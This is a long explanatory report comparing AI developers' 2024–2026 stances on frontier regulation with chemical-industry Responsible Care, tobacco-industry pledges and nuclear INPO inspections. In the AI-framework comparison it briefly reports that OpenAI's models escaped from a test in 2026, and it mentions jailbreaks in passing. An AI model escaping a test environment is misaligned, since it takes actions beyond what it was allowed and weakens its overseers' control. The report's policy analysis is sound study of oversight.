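On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to slow down. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis backed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). In July, AI company employees had asked for government help with pacing. But ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

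On 29 September, the companies got a voluntary accord at the White House, under which they agreed to police themselves. States had passed two frontier laws before 2026 and a third that year, but federal policy had returned after three years to the kind of pledge that developers made to President Biden in 2023.

#### Amodei's November plan

Amodei tried again on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and then described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily to meet them. The company had used the RSP in the same way to support SB 53, but this time the proposed law went well beyond its current practice. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the plan included:

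- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits
- outside evaluators working inside AI companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one
- government authority to block training or release.

Amodei wrote that the only way to make every company comply was "to mandate it in law". He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence, which would apply the if-then idea from the safety frameworks to the whole industry. Hassabis endorsed a proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

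### How the positions changed

| Developer | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for major changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it, citing the RSP | Wants government power to block training and release |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Lobbied against it and asked for other agreements to count | Wants a stricter SB 53 and mandatory national rules; also backed the Illinois liability shield |
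| Google and Google DeepMind | Warned that it would hurt California's AI industry | Belonged to a trade group that opposed it | Hassabis supports a slower pace and a global pact |

Meta opposed SB 1047 and belonged to a group that opposed SB 53. VandeHei and Allen's account of the November appeals includes no statement from the company. Microsoft was officially neutral on SB 1047, but its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, now says "there is no path forward without regulation".

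Anthropic has mostly used its framework to shape laws, first by arguing for flexible requirements and then by supporting a bill that provided them. OpenAI used outside agreements to resist state law and invoked its framework only after it wanted regulation. The Illinois bill would have both required a framework and used it to remove a legal threat. Having a framework doesn't commit a developer to supporting or opposing regulation, but the framework is most useful to the developer when the proposed law closely resembles it.

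### Is support for regulation self-interested?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He argued that evaluations and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies making many small, customised models can't. In September he had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that AI should be disciplined by product liability rather than an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His position on liability is close to Anthropic's in 2024, and the judgment-proof problem applies to it too.

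The concern about fixed costs is serious, and OpenAI raised it first. It told California in 2025 that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". A year later, it asked for a tougher SB 53. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said the extra staff and technology could create a "moat" against new competitors, though he added that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

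However, the proposals mostly exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's June plan had thresholds for both computing power and company size. Amodei said in 2025 that he liked SB 53's exemption partly because Anthropic didn't want to be "accused of stifling competition". A start-up would face the costs only if it grew very large or legislators lowered the threshold, which they might do if small models became more dangerous.

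The case that Anthropic is acting in its own interest is stronger when it comes to its large rivals. Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so a law that makes competitors pay for it too removes a disadvantage. The company made this point when it praised SB 53 for creating "a level playing field". The motive is self-interested, but protecting careful companies from being undercut by careless ones is also a standard reason for safety laws. The public loses only if the law requires what the leading company already does and stops short of what would work. SB 53 is open to that criticism because its fines are small and it requires no audits.

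Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A general slowdown could help a leader keep its position. But the proposed 60-to-90-day wait could hurt the leader most, because the company with the best model has the most to gain from using it to build the next one.

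Anthropic's politics have also hurt the company. It warned investors in its S-1 of a political backlash over its views on AI safety, and Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing. In the Pentagon dispute, the district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The appeals panel later upheld the supply-chain designation, but the district court's finding suggests that the warning of a backlash was more than lawyers' caution.

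The most informative test is whether a developer supports a rule that could stop its own products. Endorsing SB 53 didn't meet that test, and neither did OpenAI's blueprint, since CAISI couldn't have blocked a release. Amodei's November plan meets it on paper, but VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after his first essay, and a company risks little by supporting a power that Congress shows no sign of creating. Anthropic's objections to SB 1047 concerned the regulator, the penalties and the deadlines, so its response to a federal bill that specifies all three would be much better evidence than an essay.

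## What did the chemical industry's Responsible Care program achieve?

AI safety frameworks are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent disasters. Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety and environmental program, began in 1988, and researchers have compared thousands of participating and non-participating plants. Members don't seem to have cut toxic pollution faster than other chemical companies, and may have cut it more slowly. They may have had fewer serious accidents, but the evidence for that is weaker than it first looks. The industry spent millions of dollars advertising the program long before requiring outside audits.

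### After Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt other chemical companies too, because the public barely distinguished between them. Dow Canada had noticed this problem a few years earlier in a survey of people living at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but people farther away judged it by the industry as a whole, according to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004).

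The Canadian industry association wrote a one-page statement of principles, also called Responsible Care, in 1979. Several members balked at signing it because their lawyers feared a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, amid poor polling and the news from Bhopal, the association made the commitment a condition of membership. It hoped voluntary action would head off restrictive regulation.

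The American chemical industry was also unpopular. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990 (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). In one 1990 poll, only the tobacco industry rated lower (Gunningham, *Policing Pollution*, 1994). The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a US version of Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

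### A velvet glove

The US program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, emergency planning with neighbours, and the handling of products after they left the plant. Every company in the association had to adopt them.

The codes specified what activities companies should carry out, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no target for the size of the reduction. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

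Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the results. At first, only a consultant hired by the association saw how individual companies were doing, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the program, but it expelled none in the program's first decade. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish each other, and the association depended on its members' dues.

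The program's oversight tightened slowly. From 1994 a company could volunteer for a visit from a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether the company had, for instance, a written plan for accidents in transporting chemicals, but not whether the plan worked. The company decided who could read the team's report. In 1996 the trade association's board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place, and agreed to tell one of its committees which companies were falling behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them.

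A chief executive might well work harder to avoid being ranked 191st, knowing competitors would see it. But only members received the ranking, so customers and neighbours couldn't use it to tell the best companies from the worst.

### Advertising before results

The association planned to wait for a track record before publicising Responsible Care. Its panel of public advisers persuaded it not to wait, arguing that people would resent learning about the program late and having no say in it. This was a reasonable argument for openness, but following it meant the advertising began before anyone could know whether the program worked.

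The campaign started in April 1990, around the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day. Environmental Working Group's *Polling, PR and propaganda* (2001) describes it using the association's internal documents. The industry spent nearly $3 million on print advertisements that month and estimated that they reached 31 million households. From 1991 it committed $10 million a year for five years to public outreach, $8.5 million of it for advertising. It had tested its messages in polls and focus groups, and it emphasised a "commitment to improve performance" because its research had identified this as "the strongest message the industry can deliver".

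The Environmental Working Group campaigns against toxic chemicals, and its commentary on these documents is hostile. But the budgets and polling results come from the association's own files and are good evidence of how it sold the program. They don't show that the commitment was false, since a company can also test the wording of a true statement. By 1990 the association had ten target audiences, including employees, federal officials, local activists, and shareholders and analysts. AI developers cite their frameworks to much the same groups.

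#### Sandman's advice

In November 1990 Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told a meeting of the association that people were right to be sceptical of Responsible Care. He disliked the headline of the association's Earth Day advertisement, in which more than 170 companies called themselves responsible. The word could mean that the companies accepted the blame when something went wrong, which he thought was a good message, but it could also mean that the public could trust them, which he expected to provoke cynicism. The name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is ambiguous in the same way, and the policy's critics object to the suggestion that the public can trust the company.

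Sandman instead advised companies to claim less. He told them to admit that their record had been poor and that public pressure was forcing them to change, because this was closer to the truth and easier to believe than saying they had suddenly come to care about nature. He also told them to invite their critics to help design the program, and to accept independent environmental audits as they already accepted financial ones, so that people could track the industry's performance without having to trust it. The industry turned this idea into a slogan, "Don't trust us, track us", but didn't require outside audits for more than a decade.

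He thought the companies' own employees would be just as hard to convince. Staff in any large organisation learn which instructions to take seriously from job descriptions, performance reviews, budgets and schedules. A plant manager who expected to move on in two or three years had little reason to admit a problem that could be left to a successor. OpenAI's superalignment researchers later judged their company's commitment in a similar way when they didn't receive the computing power it had promised them.

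Many companies seem not to have followed this part of his advice. According to Moffet and colleagues, the association's own survey in 1995 found that 35% of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was, five years after the association began advertising it in national magazines.

Sandman wanted the program to succeed, which makes his doubts more telling than a campaigner's. He suspected that some executives weren't sure whether they meant what they said, and he considered this normal in an organisation that was changing. In his view, decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, can be an early stage of reform. Outsiders can tell whether a company with such a gap was reforming or pretending only from its later conduct.

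### Taking the industry at its word

In 1998 the Public Interest Research Groups (PIRGs), a campaigning organisation, tried to track the industry as the slogan suggested. *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998) describes how staff and volunteers from the PIRGs and an allied group telephoned 187 facilities owned by members of the association in 25 states. The PIRGs had generally picked the ten with the largest reported toxic releases in each state.

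Callers asked to speak to the person the company had named as its contact under federal disclosure law, then asked that person seven questions. These included which chemicals that might cause cancer or birth defects the plant had brought in and shipped out the year before, and whether it had made its emergency plans public. The callers didn't say whom they worked for, because some contacts in test calls had become guarded or hostile when they heard their employer's name.

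| Result of the calls | Facilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answered every question | 42 | 22% |
| Answered some questions | 40 | 21% |
| Could not or would not answer any | 33 | 18% |
| Callers never reached anyone who could answer | 72 | 39% |

One contact in Delaware tracked down the caller at work and threatened to discredit him. Others were friendly and sent extra material by post.

LaPlante concluded that Responsible Care was little more than public relations. The PIRGs were lobbying for stronger disclosure laws at the time, and the survey results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Failing to answer the phone is weak evidence of secrecy, and 82 of the 115 facilities that callers reached answered at least some questions. The PIRGs also didn't call companies outside the program, so the survey can't show whether members were more or less open than other companies. On the other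 hand, they scored generously, counting partial answers as complete and not checking whether answers were accurate. The survey was a fair test because the advertisements had told the public "We want you to know", and most of the plants failed it.

#### The program as a lobbying argument

The association's lobbying also conflicted with its slogan. The association was asking people to track its members while trying to limit the data they could use, although companies did have trade secrets to protect. A 1986 law, passed in response to Bhopal, made large plants report their toxic releases to a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. LaPlante reports that the association opposed the law and later sued to stop the government from adding 152 chemicals to the inventory. It also fought proposals to make companies report how they used toxic chemicals, not only how much they released.

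Moffet and colleagues found that Canada's chemical industry association increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members. Association officials credited the program with making the government more willing to consider voluntary commitments instead of rules, for example on benzene emissions. The association also said, however, that voluntary programs needed the backing of a government willing to regulate.

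Michael Givel later studied confidential documents from the US association and concluded that the program was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Nash similarly wrote that such codes had served mainly as a defence against public criticism and new rules. We can't judge how the plants performed from those motives, because a company that fears regulation may decide that polluting less is the safest way to avoid it.

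### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxics Release Inventory, the database whose creation the association had opposed. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much pollution a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

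The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than others in their sectors. From 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly, relative to their sectors, than companies outside the program. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period studied, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that membership did not cause.

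King and Lenox also checked whether the program had raised standards across the industry. After 1990, the average non-member's annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by less than two. They suggested that Responsible Care might have directed outside pressure towards companies that hadn't joined. If so, the program did some good, but largely through that pressure on non-members.

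The main difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. A company with old, dirty plants might have joined because it needed the good publicity, and then improved slowly because old plants are expensive to clean up. In that case membership would look harmful even if it made no difference. King and Lenox tried to correct for this with a second model, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left, so the second model rested on little data. King and Lenox were right to be more confident that membership hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

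Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, took a different approach to the same problem. They used the circumstances of a company's other plants, which could push the company to join the program without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose Dow faces strong local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, and when it joins, its plant in Louisiana joins too. The pressure in New Jersey wouldn't by itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner, so a change in Louisiana is more likely to be the effect of membership.

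Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership didn't reduce pollution relative to the size of the plant's workforce. In several versions of the analysis, they estimated that membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9% on this measure. In the version they published in 2013, which used more plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. For comparison, the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

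This method also assumes that pressure in one state doesn't directly affect plants in another, which could be wrong. If Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey because of pressure there and then installs it in Louisiana, the assumption fails. The researchers ran statistical checks for this problem, but such checks can't rule it out. Results from two quite different methods indicate that Responsible Care didn't speed up the reduction of toxic pollution before 2002. The finding that it made pollution worse depends more on which method one trusts.

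### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69% reduction.

Member plants had a higher accident rate than other plants in the raw figures. In a presentation of *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reported 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants, counting only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The large estimated benefit therefore depends on their model's estimate that member plants were much more dangerous to begin with and would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants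 without the program.

To reach that conclusion, the study needed a factor that led companies to join Responsible Care but didn't otherwise affect their accidents. It used the share of a company's toxic releases that federal air pollution rules already covered. A company that had to cut these releases anyway could join at little extra cost. The rules mostly led companies to capture or burn gases on their way out of the plant, which has little to do with preventing explosions. This makes the assumption plausible, but a company that responded by giving up a dangerous chemical might have reduced its accidents as well.

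There are other reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer. The estimate for accidents most closely related to the program's codes was even larger, at 5.75 fewer a year per 100 plants. Because these are a subset of all accidents, the program could have reduced them by more than it reduced the total only if other kinds had become more common. The model also implies that without the program this subset would have been more frequent than all accidents combined, which is impossible. The anomaly probably arose because there were so few accidents, only 304 in nearly 24,000 plant-years of data.

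A simpler method, which matched member plants with similar plants outside the program, produced a lower estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. That is less than a quarter of the main estimate, but the economists calculated that even this reduction would have avoided $180 million in losses each year. Matching can account only for differences that appear in the data, and unusually careful managers might have made a company both more likely to join and less likely to have accidents. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but the 69% figure is misleadingly precise.

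#### Why safety and pollution might differ

The economists explain the two results by arguing that safety cost less to improve and brought a larger financial return. A serious accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying closer attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by requiring chief executives to sign reports on their companies' performance and plants to audit themselves. Leading companies also pressed laggards at regional meetings. Workers had an obvious interest in cooperating.

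Cutting pollution often meant buying equipment or redesigning a production process. Some chemicals in the federal inventory weren't regulated, so a company might spend a great deal to reduce them and gain little. Peer pressure and a signed report could persuade a company to make an investment that was already nearly in its interest, but they gave it little reason to make a large one that wasn't.

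### Free riding on a shared label

King and Lenox thought weak enforcement had allowed companies to free ride, or benefit from others' efforts without contributing. For example, one chemical company might spend heavily on cleaner plants while another fills in its self-assessment and changes little. Both can display the Responsible Care name, and a customer or legislator who can't inspect the plants will give both some credit. The second company benefits from the first one's reputation while spending almost nothing, and the first has less reason to keep spending.

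A shared code can also hide differences between companies. Without one, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and people could learn something from its response about how seriously it took that pressure. King and Lenox called the common standard a potential "smoke screen". The code could also give a company some protection after an accident, because the company could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

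Managers of careful companies knew about this risk. Gunningham described it partly as an assurance problem, in which a company may be willing to pay its fair share, but only if it is confident that its competitors are paying theirs. Smaller firms often had older plants, thinner profits and less of a public reputation to protect. In Australia, the association that represented many of them withdrew from Responsible Care, citing the program's costs and the danger of having to disclose commercial secrets. In 1992 Robert Kennedy, Union Carbide's chief executive, conceded that critics of the industry's self-reporting "have a point" and called its voluntary reports "a random walk".

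Not every company was a free rider. Nash described interviews at 16 mid-sized companies in 1995, which found that some had changed little and some used the program mainly to promote themselves, but others had put significant money and senior managers' time into it. All 16 had started auditing the safety of their chemical carriers, and could enforce this part of the program by switching carriers. The chemical distributors' association, whose members depended on these manufacturers, later made outside checks compulsory and expelled nine companies that refused them.

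The shared label seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry had set up its program. The companies wanted this protection after Bhopal, but it also weakened one of their reasons for policing each other, since a company that suffers less from a competitor's accident has less to gain from preventing it. The label did little for the industry's reputation with the general public, at least in Canada, where polls in 1999 still showed low confidence in the industry.

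### Outside audits at last

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002. Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of the program, said the association was taking criticism such as Lenox's seriously, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association replaced the codes with a "modernized management system" and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. From 2005 it required third-party certification for the whole program. The American Chemistry Council now uses these audits in its publicity, with the line "Don't just take our word for it" on its website.

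Certification was the reform King and Lenox had hoped for, but its effect on accidents was disappointing. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare, so any benefit may have been too small to detect. Members may also have already made the easiest improvements. Or auditors may have checked management systems instead of the condition of the plant, which could leave a corroded valve unnoticed at a company with excellent written procedures.

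King and Lenox had asked for informed outsiders who could investigate individual companies and impose penalties, which goes further than issuing certificates. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's peer reviews, which a government regulator backed.

### How AI frameworks compare

Every member of the chemical industry's trade association signed up to the same Responsible Care codes, while AI developers have written separate policies. Separate policies make it easier to see who has promised what, and METR could show which frameworks left out important promises. Developers can still free ride, because they share the label "safety framework." A customer who knows only that a developer has a framework may credit that developer with safeguards that only a competitor has.

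The chemical association had to keep the support of nearly 200 companies, which held back those that wanted stricter rules. Each AI developer has its own framework and can tighten or loosen it without anyone else's approval.

Responsible Care differs most from AI safety frameworks in what outsiders can measure. The law required chemical plants to report the pollution they released each year, so researchers could discover that members of the well-advertised program were doing no better than other companies. AI frameworks address catastrophes that have not happened, and they cover perhaps a dozen companies. Even with 304 accidents and thousands of plants to study, economists struggled to estimate how much Responsible Care had improved safety. Nobody will be able to run a comparable study of AI catastrophes. Outsiders will have to judge the frameworks by lesser events, such as security incidents,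 successful jailbreaks and missed tests, and they will depend on disclosure laws to learn about many of them.

Chemical makers acted after Bhopal, a highly visible disaster, and engineers already understood a good deal about how to prevent another. To their credit, AI developers began before any catastrophe, but they are less sure what they are trying to prevent and have faced less public anger to keep them working on safety. After Bhopal, the chemical association opposed the law that made its members report their toxic releases, whereas OpenAI asked California for a stricter law after its models escaped from a test in 2026.

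Responsible Care's differing results on accidents and pollution may be the most useful precedent. If AI developers behave like chemical makers, they will keep the parts of their frameworks that cost little compared with the trouble they prevent, and neglect the parts that cost them a lot of revenue. Anthropic's record fits this pattern to some extent. It kept its safeguards against biological weapons, which let it continue selling its models, but dropped its general commitment to pause. Its November 2026 pause in releasing new advanced models is a costly exception.

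## How did tobacco companies and nuclear operators use their own programs?

Cigarette makers and nuclear operators both set up programs to reassure the public, and AI safety frameworks have something in common with each. In 1954 the cigarette makers promised to put people's health first. They later paid for campaigns against teenage smoking, which they judged by their effect on legislation. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public for more than 50 years. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear operators founded a body that inspects their plants and grades them in private. American plants have become much more reliable since then, although the inspections are only one of several likely reasons.

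### The Frank Statement

In December 1953, amid reports linking smoking to lung cancer, the heads of all but one American cigarette manufacturer consulted the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. According to *Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public policy on health*, a memorandum written after the meeting described stopping public panic as the one essential job.

The tobacco companies answered on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans. In the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC)'s *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), the manufacturers and several growers' and warehouse associations called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate closely with public health authorities and pay for research into "all phases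 of tobacco use and health". TIRC, a new body, would run the research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry. The companies also wrote that there was "no proof" that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health.

The tobacco companies offered research money, independent advisers and a statement of priorities, as a sincere company might, but they did not say what they would do if the research showed that cigarettes caused cancer. AI developers try to fill that gap with capability thresholds, which commit a company in advance to acting on a bad result.

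*Failed promises of the cigarette industry and its effect on consumer misperceptions* reports, from the companies' own files, that insiders doubted the scientific value of the research program and that the industry often withheld findings that implicated smoking. The companies also knew that their customers were misinformed about the risks. They later argued in court that their pledges were not false when made and that they had fulfilled them over the following decades. The first claim might be true of some executives in 1954, but it doesn't excuse the later silence, because a company can't cooperate closely with health authorities while hiding evidence from them.

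### Campaigns against teenage smoking

In the 1980s tobacco companies began paying for programs to discourage teenagers from smoking. In *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs* (2002), Landman, Ling and Glantz studied internal documents that lawsuits had made public, and concluded that the companies started these programs to forestall legislation. The programs presented smoking as a choice for adults and did not discuss its health dangers or how advertising promotes it.

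The best evidence of the programs' purpose is how the companies judged them. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) summarises the research, which covered nearly 500 documents. In 1991 Philip Morris planned to judge its youth initiatives by whether legislators proposed and passed fewer laws against its "sales and marketing activities", and by whether they passed laws that favoured the industry. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, had asked its lobbyists to rate the programs' value as a legislative tool. The researchers found no sign that anyone in the industry had studied whether the programs reduced smoking. Companies instead tracked press coverage and their own image, according to *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*

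SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Youth Smoking Prevention Program Discussion Paper* quotes a three-page paper from January 1991 in which the Tobacco Institute set out its strategy. The Institute wanted to reinforce the belief that teenagers smoked because of peer pressure, not advertising. It also planned to "bait anti-tobacco forces to criticize industry efforts" and then draw the media's attention to their extremism. The baiting tactic was clever because a health group that attacked a campaign against teenage smoking would look unreasonable even if its criticism was correct.

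Landman and colleagues found that the companies also used the programs worldwide to lobby against taxes, bans on indoor smoking and limits on marketing. One campaign supposedly taught parents how to keep their children from smoking. *Harmful Marketing* reports that the industry ran it in states that were considering restrictions on marketing to young people, won endorsements from doctors and legislators, and used it to persuade political leaders that they did not need to regulate. *The "We Card" program* (2010) concluded that the two main purposes of a scheme for shops that sell tobacco were to improve the industry's image and to reduce both regulation and the enforcement of existing laws. According to *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, youth programs also gave the companies a defence in court and drew money away from more effective campaigns.

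Many of these researchers work in tobacco control and wanted the industry out of prevention altogether. They also chose which documents to quote. But Philip Morris itself set the 1991 success criteria, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for leaving teenagers' smoking out of them.

### Did the campaigns reduce smoking?

An antismoking program that a company runs for political reasons might still work, so its effect on teenagers needs separate evidence. Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements ran on national television from 1998 to 2002 and showed confident teenagers explaining why they didn't smoke. During part of that period, the American Legacy Foundation's "truth" campaign attacked the industry's marketing and its efforts to obscure the dangers of smoking.

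*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) compared the truth campaign with Philip Morris's advertisements. The researchers surveyed almost 35,000 students at 83 schools from 2000 to 2002, asking how often they had seen each campaign. They compared students who recalled seeing a campaign often with those who recalled seeing it rarely, adjusting for differences such as whether their friends smoked, how much they liked taking risks and how much television they watched. Students who recalled the truth campaign were less likely to start smoking. Those who recalled Philip Morris's advertisements were no less likely to start, and were more likely to say that they would smoke soon.

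The last result is only weak evidence that the advertisements backfired, because teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes might have paid more attention to the advertisements. More than half the students dropped out of the survey, though the researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of students who tended to leave. One of the four researchers worked for the American Legacy Foundation, which had an interest in the comparison. The lack of any visible benefit is more convincing, and it agrees with the US Surgeon General's 2012 report, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes as finding that the industry had provided no evidence that its programs reduced youth smoking.

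### When assurances become evidence

In 1999 the US government sued the tobacco companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. The government had to prove that the companies had a scheme to defraud the public and had used the mail or telecommunications to advance it. Each mailing or transmission that furthered the scheme could count as a separate offence, even if it contained nothing false. A public relations campaign that a court finds fraudulent therefore involves many offences.

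Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the tobacco companies on 17 August 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She wrote that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", and found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She was not persuaded by some of the government's claims, including that the companies had intentionally kept safer cigarettes off the market.

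The companies appealed and mostly lost. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) upheld the finding, based on 108 acts, that the manufacturers had committed fraud. The court held that a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker intends it to mislead. It also held that a court can infer intent from a pattern of company research that points to a particular conclusion, so the companies' files were evidence that their advertisements were meant to mislead. The government had to show that a reasonable person would have considered the false statements important, but not that any particular smoker had relied on them. The court also said that the right to petition the government, which protects lobbying, does not protect deliberate misrepresentation.

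These principles matter for any company that advertises its safety work. If an AI developer found a serious danger in its own tests and then told customers the model was safe, it would have created evidence against itself. Its safety framework might make the case easier to prove, because the framework would show what the company had promised to test for and how seriously the company took a bad result.

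The penalties came late and were much lighter than the government had wanted. An earlier appeals court ruling prevented Kessler from ordering the companies to fund help for smokers who wanted to quit, or from fining them if youth smoking didn't fall. She did order them to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking. After years of appeals, the statements ran in 2017 and 2018, as the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* notes, more than 60 years after the Frank Statement.

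### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", because obeying government rules would not be enough to guarantee safety. That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). StoneTurn (2011), a consultancy that reviewed safety in the industry, noted that they also hoped to escape stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The cigarette makers had wanted to avoid regulation too, but the nuclear operators had much more to lose if their program failed.

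Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other utility chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". His remark inspired the title of the best-known study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012), which sets nuclear power beside banking and finance, explains why the operators were so dependent on each other. Utilities can produce electricity in other ways, so a government could respond to an accident at one nuclear plant by closing all of them. Careful operators therefore had a strong reason to worry about how others ran their reactors.

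#### Inspections and grades

INPO sends teams to each plant to assess staff knowledge, equipment, procedures and management. Some inspectors are on loan from other operators. By August 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews, an average of over 16 per plant. It also trains staff and shares lessons from accidents and near misses.

After each review, INPO briefs the operating company's chief executive in front of the company's managers. It also gives each plant a numerical grade. One chief executive told Rees about the annual meeting where INPO's president showed everyone the grades alongside the utilities' names. The president began with the utilities graded one, who received praise and a plaque, and worked down to the fours and fives, who had to sit through a "pretty frank discussion of their problems". The executive called this "management by embarrassment". He thought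 it worked because people who had risen to run a large utility couldn't bear to look like poor performers in front of their peers.

Chemical companies also received a private ranking under Responsible Care, but only after grading themselves for a decade. At INPO, the people who graded a nuclear plant had been inside it.

INPO originally sent its written reports to the whole industry. Rees noticed that their wording was tactful and restrained because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might expose them to. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Its chief executive, James Ellis, told a government commission in 2010 that the change had led to more candid discussions.

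#### Peach Bottom

INPO had trouble getting the operator of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to act on its warnings. Its inspectors found that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce standards and that the owner, Philadelphia Electric, wasn't supporting the changes the plant needed. They returned a year later and again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met its leaders privately, but the next evaluation still found a long list of faults.

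INPO then set up an industry panel, which harshly criticised the company's senior management. The board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their replacements made the changes INPO wanted. Taylor and Wolak report that safety and reliability improved. But the NRC had also put pressure on the company by ordering the plant to shut down in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The shutdown must have made the board more willing to listen.

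#### Insurance and the regulator

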